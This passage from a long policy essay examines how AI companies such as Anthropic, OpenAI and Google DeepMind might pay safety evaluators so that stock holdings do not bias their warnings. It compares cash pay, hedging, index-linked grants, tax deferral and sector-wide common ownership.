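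A bonus for thorough, reproducible tests, whatever they find, avoids most of the problems with rewarding evaluators for being right. A commenter on Scholl's post suggested paying evaluators nothing until they had credible proof, and then a huge prize. Another replied that only people with other income could afford to take the job, and that evaluators short of money would be easier to influence. The prize would also give evaluators a reason to exaggerate. And if the company listened to a warning and fixed the model, nobody might ever know whether the danger had been real.

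Paying cash for future work also leaves evaluators with the stock they already own. At Anthropic, an employee with $10 million of stock could sell $1 million on the first trading day and another $3.5 million after the annual results. A 2% fall would then cost the employee $110,000 on the remaining $5.5 million. The lock-up ends after at most 180 days for most holders, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but they don't have to sell then. A company that wanted evaluators without a stake would have to require them to sell on a fixed schedule. It would also have to stop them from using their larger salaries to buy its shares, since buying shares is easy once a company is listed.

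### What it would cost

Anthropic could afford to pay for new work in cash. NDTV Profit reports that the company expects to book its remaining $23.7 billion of RSU expense over a weighted average of about 2.1 years. That is about $4.5 million per employee. Spread evenly over 2.1 years, the cost is roughly $11.3 billion a year, or $2.1 million per employee. Anthropic's other equity awards would add about $2.4 billion a year on the same basis.

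At the end of June, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint. Paying a year's RSU expense in cash would use about 9% of that total. The company then received about $79.4 billion from its listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That alone would cover the expense for about seven years.

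Dividing the $23.7 billion by the headcount of about 5,300 gives only a rough idea of the cost per person. The $23.7 billion is the awards' value when Anthropic granted them. It excludes awards made after June and includes some to people who aren't employees. The headcount is from the end of September, after another three months of hiring.

Grant-date values are still a reasonable guide to the cost of future pay, because $1 million of stock and $1 million of cash cost Anthropic the same on the day it makes an offer. But these values are a very poor guide to the cost of buying out existing awards, because the owners would expect today's price. The table compares the cost of several schemes with the $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held on 30 September. It assumes, for illustration, that the company has 100 risk evaluators.

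| What Anthropic replaces with cash | Approximate cost | Share of cash and short-term investments |
|---|---|---|
| RSU pay for 100 risk evaluators | $0.2 billion a year | 0.2% |
| RSU pay for all staff | $11.3 billion a year | 9% |
| All existing RSUs, at $83 a share | $85 billion once | 65% |
| All existing RSUs and options, at $83 a share | $227 billion once | 172% |

Cost is therefore a poor reason not to pay evaluators in cash. Paying the whole staff in cash would be harder to afford, because Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, The Tech Portal reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. At the annual rate above, six months of RSU expense would be about $5.6 billion, and paying that in cash would turn the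 surplus into a deficit. The change would affect reported profits much less, since Anthropic has to record its RSUs as an expense after the listing anyway.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. In the 2024 discussion of Scholl's post, one commenter estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large labs earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would therefore cost about $600 million more a year. Others replied that evaluators were only a small fraction of the staff, and that OpenAI, which was reportedly already losing $5 billion a year, could almost certainly raise another $600 million.

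That estimate is now far too low. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, which comes to $1.5 billion a year for every thousand employees. The company lost $21 billion in 2025, and Mint reports that its losses have since grown. It could still pay in cash by selling investors the shares it would otherwise give staff. If the investors paid a fair price, existing owners would be diluted about as much as if staff had received the shares.

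But this would make salaries depend on investors continuing to buy, and they might stop if OpenAI stopped releasing models. An evaluator might then worry that her warning could cost everyone their pay. She would worry much less if the company already had the money in the bank, so cash pay would probably protect an evaluator's independence better at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

### Whether a warning should cost money

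A commenter who had made a similar proposal before Scholl described the strongest objection he knew. If evaluators own as much stock as everyone else, a warning that might lower its value is a costly signal, which people can trust more because the evaluators could lose money by sending it. Colleagues may also see these evaluators as their own, and be more willing to respect a decision that costs them money. He still thought companies should pay evaluators in cash, given what he knew about them.

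An example with invented numbers shows why the objection has some force. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash warns about 90 of the dangerous models and raises 180 false alarms, so only a third of her warnings are correct. An evaluator who holds stock is more reluctant to warn. She warns about 60 of the dangerous models and raises 45 false alarms, so 57% of her warnings are correct. Colleagues are right to take each warning from the evaluator with stock more seriously, but she misses 40 dangerous models, compared with 10 for the evaluator paid in cash.

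Which evaluator is more useful depends on what the company does after a warning. If every warning cancelled a release, 180 false alarms would be very expensive, and managers would soon stop listening. But if a warning leads to a second round of tests, a false alarm takes up a few days or weeks, and the company can find out which warnings are sound, whereas it can't investigate a warning that nobody gave. Companies can also repeat most safety tests before a release, so they have little need to judge a warning by what the person lost by giving it.

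Another commenter objected to relying on a costly signal at all. Ideally, an evaluator estimates the risk and the company responds under rules it set in advance, so her loyalty and personal losses shouldn't matter. If they do, the company's risk management is broken. The first commenter agreed but didn't expect to see a system that worked. That is a fair point about the present, but a company willing to change how it pays evaluators could presumably also agree in advance how to respond to them.

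Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how hard it is to tell a costly signal from a disinterested one. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he left after four months because he feared that AI could kill everyone, two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested. If his grant vested evenly over four years with a six-month cliff, he was two months away from receiving an eighth of it, which would have been $500,000 on a $4 million grant.

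NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasts Coxon with others who quit big AI companies over safety, most of whom, it reports, stayed for years and cashed out their stock first. It suggests that giving up real money makes a warning harder to dismiss. Coxon instead asked people to trust him because he had no stake, telling Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

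Coxon's case doesn't settle the matter. His resignation post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios reported that he had given up his equity, so most of its readers probably didn't know about that sacrifice. He also still owned stock in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main rival. He could lose money if his warning slowed the whole industry, but might gain if it hurt only Anthropic. Coxon also resigned in public, while the pay of risk evaluators matters mostly for people who stay and report problems internally.

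Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, is closer to that situation. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. He stayed at the company. If he owns much of its stock, as someone so senior probably does, his statement was a costly signal and shows that stock doesn't silence everyone. But his job gives people an obvious reason to listen to him whether or not he owns stock.

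In other fields, regulators have generally preferred evaluators with no financial stake in what they evaluate. US rules bar auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, even though a critical report would be more credible from a shareholder, who could lose money by it. Outsiders can check whether an auditor owns stock much more easily than whether owning it has biased her, and the same is true of staff at AI companies. The new Anthropic employee thought there would be some extra benefit in the public seeing that safety staff had no financial conflict of interest, though he was more concerned about whether they were actually biased.

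### Who already works without employer stock

Anthropic has applied this principle to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which now elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. When the trust launched, Anthropic described its five members as "financially disinterested", with arrangements designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. In the announcement, Anthropic noted that companies often pay directors in stock to align them with shareholders, but said that AI could greatly affect people who are neither shareholders nor customers.

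This shows that an AI company can give people real power without giving them stock. But the trustees don't test models or approve ordinary releases, and two of the directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, own a lot of stock. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees, who have a financial interest in the company, can together overrule the trust, though only if enough of them agree.

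Netflix, the best-known example among ordinary companies, lets employees choose each year how much of their eligible pay to take in salary and how much in stock options. A large company can evidently run such a system, but choice is a poor way to deal with a conflict of interest. The AI staff who were most confident about the next model would tend to choose options, while those who already doubted it would take cash. The people whose optimism most needed checking would then have the largest financial incentives, so cash would have to be compulsory for risk evaluators.

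Netflix's experience also suggests that people's views of stock depend on its price. Toonkel reports in *Netflix Employees Press for More Pay Flexibility* that staff pressed for less exposure to the stock after a collapse in the share price wiped out the value of every option granted since 2018. But to compete for staff, Netflix also dropped its rule of giving options only to employees who took less salary, as Peers reports in *Netflix Reverses Stock Option Policy in Hunt for Talent*. From 2023, its two co-chief executives and its chief operating officer could no longer choose all cash and had to take options for at least half of the pay they could allocate. Boards usually want leaders to care about the share price, so an AI company that paid its leaders in cash would go against ordinary practice.

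Evaluators outside the companies are already paid in cash. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says it pays technical staff a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". Most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, plus a generous pension. The top of that range is about a sixteenth of what OpenAI's British subsidiary spent per employee in 2025. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, which measures what frontier models can do, have no shares to give.

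These organisations show that skilled people will test models without owning any part of the companies that make them. Their staff still have other reasons to avoid annoying those companies. A tester may hope to work for OpenAI one day, and an outside organisation usually needs a company's permission to examine a model before its release.

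## Replacing employer stock with a diversified portfolio

AI company staff can also reduce their stake in their employer without giving up investment gains by swapping its stock for shares in a broad mix of companies. An engineer with $10 million of her employer's stock would lose $200,000 if a delay lowered the share price by 2%. If she instead held $10 million in an index fund with 2% of its money in her employer, the same fall would cost her $4,000. She would still own a little of every other large AI company through the fund, so a slowdown across the whole industry could still affect her.

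The table compares four ways of making the swap for someone who pays US tax.

| Route | Who must agree | When it becomes possible | Tax | Exposure to the employer that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index-linked grant | The employer | On the day of the grant | Income tax when the company pays out | Almost none through the share price |
| Sale and reinvestment | The employer, through its trading rules or a tender offer | After vesting and any lock-up | Little on newly delivered RSUs, a lot on old shares bought cheaply | All unvested stock |
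| Exchange fund | The fund's manager and usually the employer | After vesting and any lock-up | None until the employee sells what she gets from the fund | All unvested stock, plus the fund's own holding |
| Short sale or put options | A broker and the employer, which often refuses | Once the company is listed | Varies, and can fall due before she has sold anything | Little through the share price, but losing her job can cost more |

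### Selling shares as they vest

The simplest method is to sell shares as soon as they vest and put the money in a diversified fund. For RSUs, this adds almost no tax, because the employee owes income tax when the shares are delivered whether or not she sells them, and a same-day sale leaves hardly any gain to tax. Keeping the shares is much like using a cash bonus to buy the employer's stock.

Google's staff can replace their stock with a diversified portfolio fairly easily, because shares of its parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded and staff can sell them outside Google's periodic blackout windows. OpenAI's staff have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. It has arranged sales regularly, including one of $6.6 billion in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. Private companies can also block sales that staff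 arrange themselves. Before its listing, Anthropic warned against transferring its stock, or any interest in that stock, without the company's approval, according to Forge, a marketplace for private-company shares.

Even when staff can sell, many don't want to. In February 2026 outside investors lined up $5 billion to $6 billion to buy shares from current and former Anthropic staff with at least a year's service. The offer closed in April below the $6 billion investors wanted, because employees held on to shares ahead of the listing, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*, relaying a Bloomberg report. Those employees gained when the shares listed at more than three times the offer price. But voluntary selling, like Netflix's choice between salary and options, tends to leave the most stock with the people most confident about the company.

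Since its listing, Anthropic has had unusually strict rules on how staff sell their shares. The first public sign came in July, when The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reported that the company was considering making all staff use 10b5-1 plans, which are written instructions that fix sales in advance. Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans* explains that listed companies normally let most employees sell during the weeks after quarterly results. Even for directors and executives, only 13% of companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, require or encourage trading solely through such plans, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language account of The Information's report. That account links the idea to Anthropic's habit of sharing information freely with staff, to whom Amodei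 gives long talks twice a month.

Anthropic adopted the idea for sales after the two opening windows. Mint reports that staff will have to set up their plans during a five-day period around each quarter's results. An employee who decides to diversify just after one of these periods closes will wait nearly three months for the next, and about five months in all if the 60-day delay applies to her. According to the schedule in Financial Express, the lock-up on most staff's remaining shares ends by about 17 May 2027, or sooner if the first-quarter results come out before then.

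These plans limit conflicts of interest better than ordinary trading windows do, because an employee who plans to sell a fixed number of shares each month commits to the sales before she knows what the next safety tests will find. But Anthropic's rules govern how staff sell and don't require them to sell, so an employee who never sets up a plan can keep all her remaining stock.

Anthropic has a good reason to spread out share sales by its whole workforce. The prospectus allowed staff and other eligible insiders to sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day, worth $26 billion at the listing price. Gulf News reports that only about 6% of the company was publicly tradable, and that the shares fell as much as 10% in premarket trading the next day amid fears of insider selling. Risk evaluators are a much smaller group. If Anthropic has 100 of them with $10 million of stock each, they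 own about 12 million shares, compared with the 980 million sold in the listing. The company could have asked its underwriters to let them sell all their shares on the first day, with little effect on the price.

Selling vested shares doesn't remove an employee's exposure to unvested ones. An evaluator granted $4 million of RSUs still has half of them unvested after two years, even if she sold the rest as soon as they vested. A 2% fall in the share price at that point would cost her $40,000. If the company gives her a new grant every year, her exposure never falls to zero.

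### Alex Turner's attempt to hedge

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, faced this problem when he took a job at Google DeepMind that came with Google stock vesting monthly over four years. He wanted to make decisions about research and releases without thinking that a risky choice might make him richer. He was first inclined to decline the stock, but he hadn't realised how much of his pay it was. Turner (TurnTrout) and Oliver Habryka (habryka), who runs the forum LessWrong, looked for a way to offset his exposure to the stock in a discussion on the site.

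Hedging means making a second investment that gains when the first one loses. The most direct method is a short sale, in which an investor borrows shares, sells them at today's price and buys them back later to return them. Suppose the evaluator with $4 million of RSUs (about 48,200 shares at $83) sells the same number of shares short. If the price halves, her RSUs lose $2 million and the short sale gains $2 million. As long as she keeps her job until everything vests, she ends up with $4 million before tax whatever the share price does.

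An employee who hedges her unvested shares by short selling could lose money if she leaves early. Suppose she sells short $4 million of company stock to hedge a grant of the same value, the share price doubles, and she loses her job after a year. A quarter of her shares have vested and are worth $2 million, but she has lost $4 million on the short sale. She is $2 million worse off than if she had received no stock, while a colleague who left at the same time without a hedge has gained $2 million. The hedge was meant to make her more independent, but it has given her a much stronger reason to fear dismissal.

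Habryka proposed a private contract in which a buyer would agree on a price now and pay it each time some of Turner's shares vested. The contract would end if Turner left Google. Habryka thought Turner could probably find a buyer if he was willing to lose 10% of the stock's value, but would struggle if he wanted to lose less than 2%. On a $4 million grant, those losses would be $400,000 and $80,000. Turner was willing to pay 2%, though he worried more about the time and stress. Paying 2% seems reasonable even on purely financial grounds, because one commenter estimated that an investor with a fairly normal attitude to risk should pay about 4% a year to avoid having everything in a single giant company.

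Turner preferred a costless collar to a short sale. He would buy put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a set price, and pay for them by selling someone else the right to buy his shares. Together the options would limit both his losses and his gains. But he might have to provide more collateral if the price rose, and he didn't know how long he would stay. If he added collars gradually to deal with this, the later ones might lock in a lower price.

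Buying put options alone is simpler but expensive. Under the standard pricing formula, a one-year option to sell at today's price costs about 14% of the share's value if the share has an annual volatility of 40%, or roughly $550,000 on $4 million of stock. The evaluator would have less to fear from a delay, but she would still keep the gains from any rise in the price, including one that followed a successful launch.

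Because of tax, a complete hedge can leave the evaluator worse off when the stock rises. If the price doubles and all her RSUs vest, she owes income tax on $8 million. Under US law, she can deduct the $4 million loss on the short sale only from other investment gains and up to $3,000 a year of ordinary income. With a 40% tax rate and no other gains, she keeps about $800,000, compared with $2.4 million if the price hadn't moved. This gives her a financial reason to hope that her employer does badly. For shares she already owns, the US can treat a short sale as an actual sale, making tax on any gain due immediately.

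Habryka also thought that a hedge couldn't remove all of Turner's financial interest in Google, because his job security and salary would still depend on how well the company did. He hoped only to put Turner in about the same position as someone paid without stock. One commenter thought the social effects of working at a company were also large and much harder to hedge, but that it was still worth spending 20 hours to get rid of the financial ones.

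Others doubted the problem was worth so much trouble. One commenter argued that Google's share price depends mostly on its advertising business and the wider economy, so a single researcher has little effect on it. An executive working on safety at Google wrote that he basically never thinks about the share price in his normal work. He made an exception for public statements, where a mistake could cause a public relations disaster.

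Habryka replied that Turner might one day help control a "stop button" for Google's AI research, and that pressing it would have a huge effect on the stock. Habryka would be more comfortable giving that job to someone who had already committed to having no exposure to the stock. Turner said he could adopt a more expensive hedge if he became important. Habryka's approach looks safer, because hedging becomes harder with seniority. US law bars directors and senior officers of listed companies from selling their employer's stock short.

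When Turner received his contract, it referred to "a prohibition on any Google employee hedging Google stock", which he thought probably ruled out most workarounds. One reader wondered whether the ban covered only hedges based on inside information. Another said that Google, like many listed companies, forbids staff from shorting its stock or trading options on it. A private agreement to sell shares to a friend at a fixed price would probably break the rule too, because it is also a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the stock.

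Companies have understandable reasons for these bans. Shareholders want staff to lose money when they do, and an insider who has bet against the company could profit by leaking bad news. But a blanket ban also stops an evaluator who only wants to be financially neutral. An employer could exempt evaluators and arrange the contracts itself, although granting them something other than stock would be easier.

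The rules at Anthropic and OpenAI are less clear. US regulations require listed companies to describe their hedging policies in the proxy statements they send shareholders before director elections, so Anthropic's first proxy statement should show whether it has a similar ban. Lock-up agreements usually forbid hedging even if company policy doesn't. OpenAI has no listed shares to sell short.

### Grants that don't follow the employer's share price

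Turner considered asking Google to give him a fixed dollar amount of stock at each vesting date, whatever the share price. This would remove nearly all his exposure if he sold the shares as soon as they vested, and Google wouldn't need to pay him in cash. Google would bear the risk instead, because delivering $1 million of stock would take about 12,000 shares at $83 but 24,000 if the price halved. The idea suits a listed company such as Alphabet or Anthropic. An OpenAI employee would receive shares she couldn't readily sell, so her exposure would build up again.

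Linking the evaluator's pay to an index would also let the unvested part grow. Suppose the company promises her $4 million, tied to a broad stock index, and pays out a quarter each year. If the index has risen 20% by the end of the first year, she receives $1.2 million. She receives almost the same amount even if her employer's stock has halved. If the employer made up 2% of the index, that fall would lower the index by only 1% and reduce her payment by about $12,000.

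The company can protect itself from changes in the index by buying $4 million of an index fund on the day of the grant. The fund will then be worth about as much as the company owes the evaluator. For 100 evaluators, this would take $400 million upfront, about 0.3% of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The evaluator would still rely on her employer to keep its promise, which is more of a concern at a company losing as much money as OpenAI.

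For an evaluator who invests her salary anyway, an index-linked grant has much the same effect on her incentives as $1 million a year in extra cash. Unlike the extra cash, the grant gives her a reason to stay, because she loses the unpaid part if she leaves. The risk of losing it also brings back the fear of dismissal, so an index-linked grant needs the same protection for dismissed evaluators as cash instalments do.

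Press accounts of pay at Anthropic and OpenAI describe salaries, bonuses, options and RSUs, and Turner's offer from Google DeepMind included ordinary Google stock. None of these sources mentions index-linked pay at an AI lab, but that is only weak evidence that no lab offers it, since an employer could agree to it privately with a few people. Any of these companies could try it with the next evaluator it hires, because it needs no new law or financial product.

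### Old shares and the tax on selling them

Early employees may face a large tax bill when they diversify, because their vested shares may have cost them almost nothing. An employee who paid $1 a share and sells $10 million of stock at $83 has a gain of nearly $9.9 million. At the top federal rate of 23.8% on long-term gains, she owes about $2.35 million, before any state tax. She can avoid the tax by donating the shares, but that doesn't help with money she wants to keep.

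An exchange fund lets her postpone the tax. Investors with large holdings in different companies put their shares into a common pool, and each receives a stake in it. US law doesn't treat this as a sale if the fund meets certain conditions. To meet one of them, these funds keep at least 20% of their assets in things such as property. After seven years she can take out a mixture of shares, and she pays tax only when she sells them. If she leaves sooner, she usually gets her original stock back.

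Exchange funds generally accept only wealthy investors, and a manager who wants a balanced pool can't take unlimited stock from one company. That could be a serious obstacle for Anthropic staff, since many of them have the same shares to contribute. US disclosure rules also list these funds as a form of hedging, so a company that bans hedging may forbid them too. An employee who gets in still has some exposure to Anthropic through the pool. If Anthropic made up 5% of it, a 2% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost her $10,000 on a $10 million stake, compared with $200,000 if she had kept her shares.

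The US government has a simpler arrangement for its own staff, because new officials sometimes have to sell investments that conflict with their duties, and a large tax bill could put good candidates off. Under 26 U.S.C. 1043, an executive branch official can ask for a certificate of divestiture before selling. The Office of Government Ethics issues one if the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with conflict-of-interest rules, or if a congressional committee requires it as a condition of confirmation. If the official puts the proceeds into US government debt or an approved diversified fund within 60 days, she owes the tax only when she sells the new investment. Federal judges and officials' spouses and dependent children can also get certificates.

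An Anthropic engineer who took a federal job testing AI models could therefore qualify for this deferral. If she moved to Anthropic's own evaluation team instead, she would have to pay the tax when she sold her stock, although the stock would create much the same conflict of interest. Only Congress can extend the law to cover her.

A private employer could copy the rest of the scheme by requiring evaluators to sell conflicting stock, giving them 60 days to reinvest in approved funds, and compensating them for the tax they pay early. The compensation needn't cover the whole tax bill, because the government scheme only delays payment. If the early employee's new investments grew by 6% a year and she sold them after ten years, a certificate would leave her with about $1.4 million more after tax. To match that, her employer would have to pay her about $1.5 million today, which would leave her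 roughly $900,000 after tax at a 40% rate. This is a large sum, but few evaluators are likely to have so much stock that cost them so little, and those with newly delivered RSUs would need almost no compensation.

Congress could also extend certificates to evaluators at private AI companies. To stop companies from calling ordinary engineers "evaluators" to get them a tax break, someone outside the company would need to confirm that each person's work affects whether a model is released. The Office of Government Ethics already makes a similar judgement about officials, but it can rely on federal conflict-of-interest rules that have no equivalent for AI company staff.

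## Why holdings across the AI sector still reward speed

A diversified fund protects an engineer against a fall in her employer's shares, but much of the fund may be invested in other AI companies. How much those holdings matter depends on whether her employer slows down alone or the whole industry slows down with it.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

Suppose the engineer works for one of five AI companies of equal value. The figures here are invented. If her employer pauses alone, its shares fall 20% as customers leave, and shares in each of the four rivals rise 5% as customers arrive. If all five companies pause, shares in each fall 15%. A broad index has 30% of its money in the five companies, split equally, and neither kind of pause moves the rest of the market.

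| Where she keeps $10 million | Loss in a unilateral pause | Loss in an industry-wide pause |
|---|---|---|
| Employer stock | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| Equal basket of the five companies | Zero | $1.5 million |
| Broad index | Zero | $450,000 |
| Cash | Zero | Zero |

With the basket, she loses $400,000 on her employer if it pauses alone, but she gains $100,000 on each rival, which offsets the loss. Swapping employer stock for a sector basket therefore removes the financial loss from a unilateral pause, but she would still bear the full loss if the labs slowed together. This is a serious gap because AI leaders have been more willing to discuss slowing together than slowing alone.

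The basket breaks even in a unilateral pause only if the rivals gain exactly what her employer loses. If some customers wait and the rivals rise only 3%, she loses $160,000. If investors take the pause as a sign that regulators will soon stop everyone, and the rivals fall 5%, she loses $800,000. She also needs to own the companies that gain, and an Anthropic engineer can't easily buy shares in OpenAI. If she divided her $10 million among her employer and only three of the four rivals, a unilateral pause would cost her $125,000. Someone who owned only a rival's stock, as Coxon did after leaving Anthropic, would gain from the same pause.

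Most employees have far more influence over their employer's next release than over the industry. Suppose an evaluator's warning has a 5% chance of causing her employer alone to pause. She expects to lose $100,000 if she holds $10 million of employer stock, and nothing if she holds the same amount in the basket. If the warning also has a 0.1% chance of causing an industry-wide pause instead, her expected loss rises by $1,500 with either holding. The basket removes nearly all of her conscious financial reason to keep quiet. But a chief executive with $1 billion in the basket and a 5% chance of bringing about an industry-wide pause would still expect to lose $7.5 million.

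A sector basket is thus a much weaker remedy for leaders, and for staff who advise governments, than for people who test models. It may not be enough for testers either. If unnoticed bias depends on how much someone has at stake, the evaluator's $1.5 million stake in the industry's speed could still bias her, even though she has little influence over that speed. Mills reports that independent safety groups are also distrusted, partly because the AI research community shares a pool of investors and funders.

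### What common ownership does to competition

Economists have studied a version of this problem among shareholders. Common ownership means the same investors holding stakes in several competing companies. In the standard theory, a manager who serves such investors maximises

own profit + weight × rivals' profits

The weight depends on how much of the rivals each shareholder owns and how much influence that shareholder has over the manager. If the shareholders own nothing in the company's rivals, the weight is zero and the manager competes as hard as possible. If each shareholder owns the same fraction of every company, the weight is one and the manager behaves as if the companies had merged.

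Suppose each of the five AI companies is worth $1 trillion. A unilateral pause costs the employer $200 billion and raises its rivals' combined value by $200 billion. A manager who gives the rivals' gains and losses a weight of zero counts a loss of $200 billion. That loss falls to $100 billion at a weight of one half and to nothing at a weight of one. An industry-wide pause costs the employer $150 billion and the rivals $600 billion, so the manager counts a loss of $150 billion at a weight of zero, $450 billion at one half and $750 billion at one. In theory, then, common ownership makes a manager more willing to pause alone and less willing to join an industry-wide pause. The engineer's loss in an industry-wide pause, by contrast, stays at $1.5 million, because she has to sell employer stock to buy the other shares.

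In the best-known test of the theory, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) studied US airlines, which had many of the same fund managers among their largest shareholders. They found that from 2001 to 2014, fares on a route rose as common ownership of the airlines flying it increased. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate owners. Investors might buy airlines because they expect fares to rise, so the researchers also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager. That deal changed the airlines' ownership for reasons that had little to do with any particular route, and fares again rose more where it increased common ownership.

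Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) dispute this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. The original study's measure of common ownership combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of a route's passengers. Dennis and colleagues found that the measure's link with fares came from the passenger shares, not the ownership. Because fares affect how many passengers an airline carries, this link reveals little about owners' effect on fares. They also found that the result was sensitive to how researchers treat shareholders' stakes while an airline is bankrupt.

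This criticism is strong enough that the airline study can't settle whether common ownership softens competition. A fund manager with stakes in thousands of companies also seems unlikely to tell an airline what to charge on one route. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* that the manager doesn't need to. They found that executives' wealth depends less on their own company's performance when the company's investors also own more of its competitors. Executives with less to gain from beating a rival may compete less hard without being told to.

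A pause is a decision about research, though, and common ownership can either encourage or discourage research. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) uses a model to explain why. A company that develops a better product takes customers from its rivals, so people who own all the companies have less reason to pay for the research. But if the rivals can learn from the discovery, those owners also profit from the rivals' use of it, which gives them more reason to fund research. Both effects apply to AI companies, because customers can switch models easily and researchers take methods with them when they change jobs. The paper's model therefore gives no clear prediction about whether shared owners would want AI research to go faster or slower.

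Evidence from drug development suggests that investors who own stakes in competing companies may focus on cutting duplicated work. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, found that venture capital investors with stakes in competing pharmaceutical start-ups tended to withhold funding from the one that lagged behind and hold back its projects. An AI investor who did the same might close the third-best lab and let the leader continue at full speed. Having one fewer close rival could make it easier for the leader to slow down, but its owners would have no new reason to want that.

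AI company staff fit this theory only partly, because they don't control their employers. An evaluator who owns the sector basket can't set the research budget or replace the chief executive. Her influence comes from her test results and from the trouble she would cause by leaving. Company leaders fit much better, arguably better than the fund managers who own shares in competing airlines. A chief executive whose wealth was spread evenly across all the leading labs would be a common owner who also makes the company's decisions, so nobody would have to explain how shareholders influenced him.

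People worried about racing would welcome some loss of competition. A chief executive who owned as much of each rival as of his own company would have far less to lose by letting a rival release first or by telling it about a dangerous flaw, which is an advantage of the sector basket over employer stock. However, the basket would weaken only his fear of losing to the other labs, and he would still profit if the whole sector grew quickly. It would also give him a reason to keep prices high, so competition authorities might object to paying AI executives in one another's shares.

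Condon (2020) makes a case for much broader ownership in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, using climate change as her example. An investor who owns a little of everything loses money when an oil company cuts production, but also owns businesses that a warmer climate would damage. If that damage is large enough, the investor gains by making the oil company pollute less. An index fund likewise owns the banks, hospitals and shops that a serious AI accident could harm.

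Suppose that, unless the five companies all pause, there is some chance of an accident that would halve their value and take 20% off the rest of the market. A selfish owner of the sector basket would lose 15% in the pause and 50% in the accident, so she would favour the pause only if the chance of an accident exceeded 30%. A selfish owner of the broad index would lose 4.5% in the pause and 29% in the accident, so she would favour the pause once the chance exceeded about 16%. Someone holding only cash would have no financial reason to oppose the pause.

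Broad ownership therefore helps, but a one-in-six chance of disaster is still far too high a threshold for a safety decision. Deaths affect a portfolio only through share prices. Condon's argument also works best for very large funds that can influence how companies behave, and an engineer with $10 million in an index fund has no such influence through her shares.

### How much of a broad index is an AI holding

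The 30% in the example is close to the five largest technology companies' actual share of the S&P 500, which is 29% according to UA.News' *Ten stocks account for 39% of S&P 500 capitalization*, which relays a Fortune report. But that group only roughly matches the companies a pause would hurt. It includes Apple, which cut its capital spending to $9 billion in its latest financial year while Microsoft was doubling its own, according to finanzen.ch's *NVIDIA-Aktie unter Druck* (2026). It also leaves out most chipmakers and all the power companies that supply data centres.

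*The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) uses a wider list, based on a JPMorgan strategist's work, of 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. On 11 October these 41 companies made up 48.68% of the index. If they all fell 15% in an industry-wide pause, $10 million in an S&P 500 fund would lose about $730,000, which is more than the $450,000 in the example and nearly half the loss on the sector basket.

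Some of this concentration reflects the size of a few companies. The ten largest made up almost 40% of the S&P 500 by mid-2025, a level not seen since the mid-1960s, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *In the Shadows of Giants*. The share was still about 40% in November 2026, when eight of the ten were technology companies, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Doesn't answer the big questions*.

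A fall in AI shares that autumn offers a rough check on the example. *Why Has the Stock Market Gotten so Volatile?* (Laidley, 2026) reports that from 6 October to late November, an index of US technology companies fell about 24%, while an index of the whole US market fell a little over 11%. A $10 million holding would have lost about $2.4 million in the technology index and $1.1 million in the broad one. Technology companies made up 37% of the broad index at the start, and communications companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, made up another 8.5%. Together, these two groups accounted for effectively all of the broad index's decline.

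That supports the assumption that other shares needn't fall along with AI shares. Bianco had also found, before most of the fall, that the six-month correlation between AI companies and the rest had turned slightly negative. But the example was too optimistic about the index, mainly because AI-related companies now make up more than 30% of it.

An industry-wide pause might affect share prices differently. Laidley attributes the fall to several causes, including the cost of data centres, the prospect of higher interest rates and an expected slowdown in data centre construction after the US elections. Of these, only the slowdown is much like a pause. Investors were also reacting to the resignation of the chipmaker Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who returned 11 days later. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 38% over the period, which alone took 2.8 percentage points off the broad index, or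 $280,000 off a $10 million holding.

Nvidia matters far more to most index funds than Anthropic does. Anthropic joined MSCI's global indexes at the close of trading on 30 November and is due to join FTSE Russell's on 21 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. It joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies listed on Nasdaq, the same day, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

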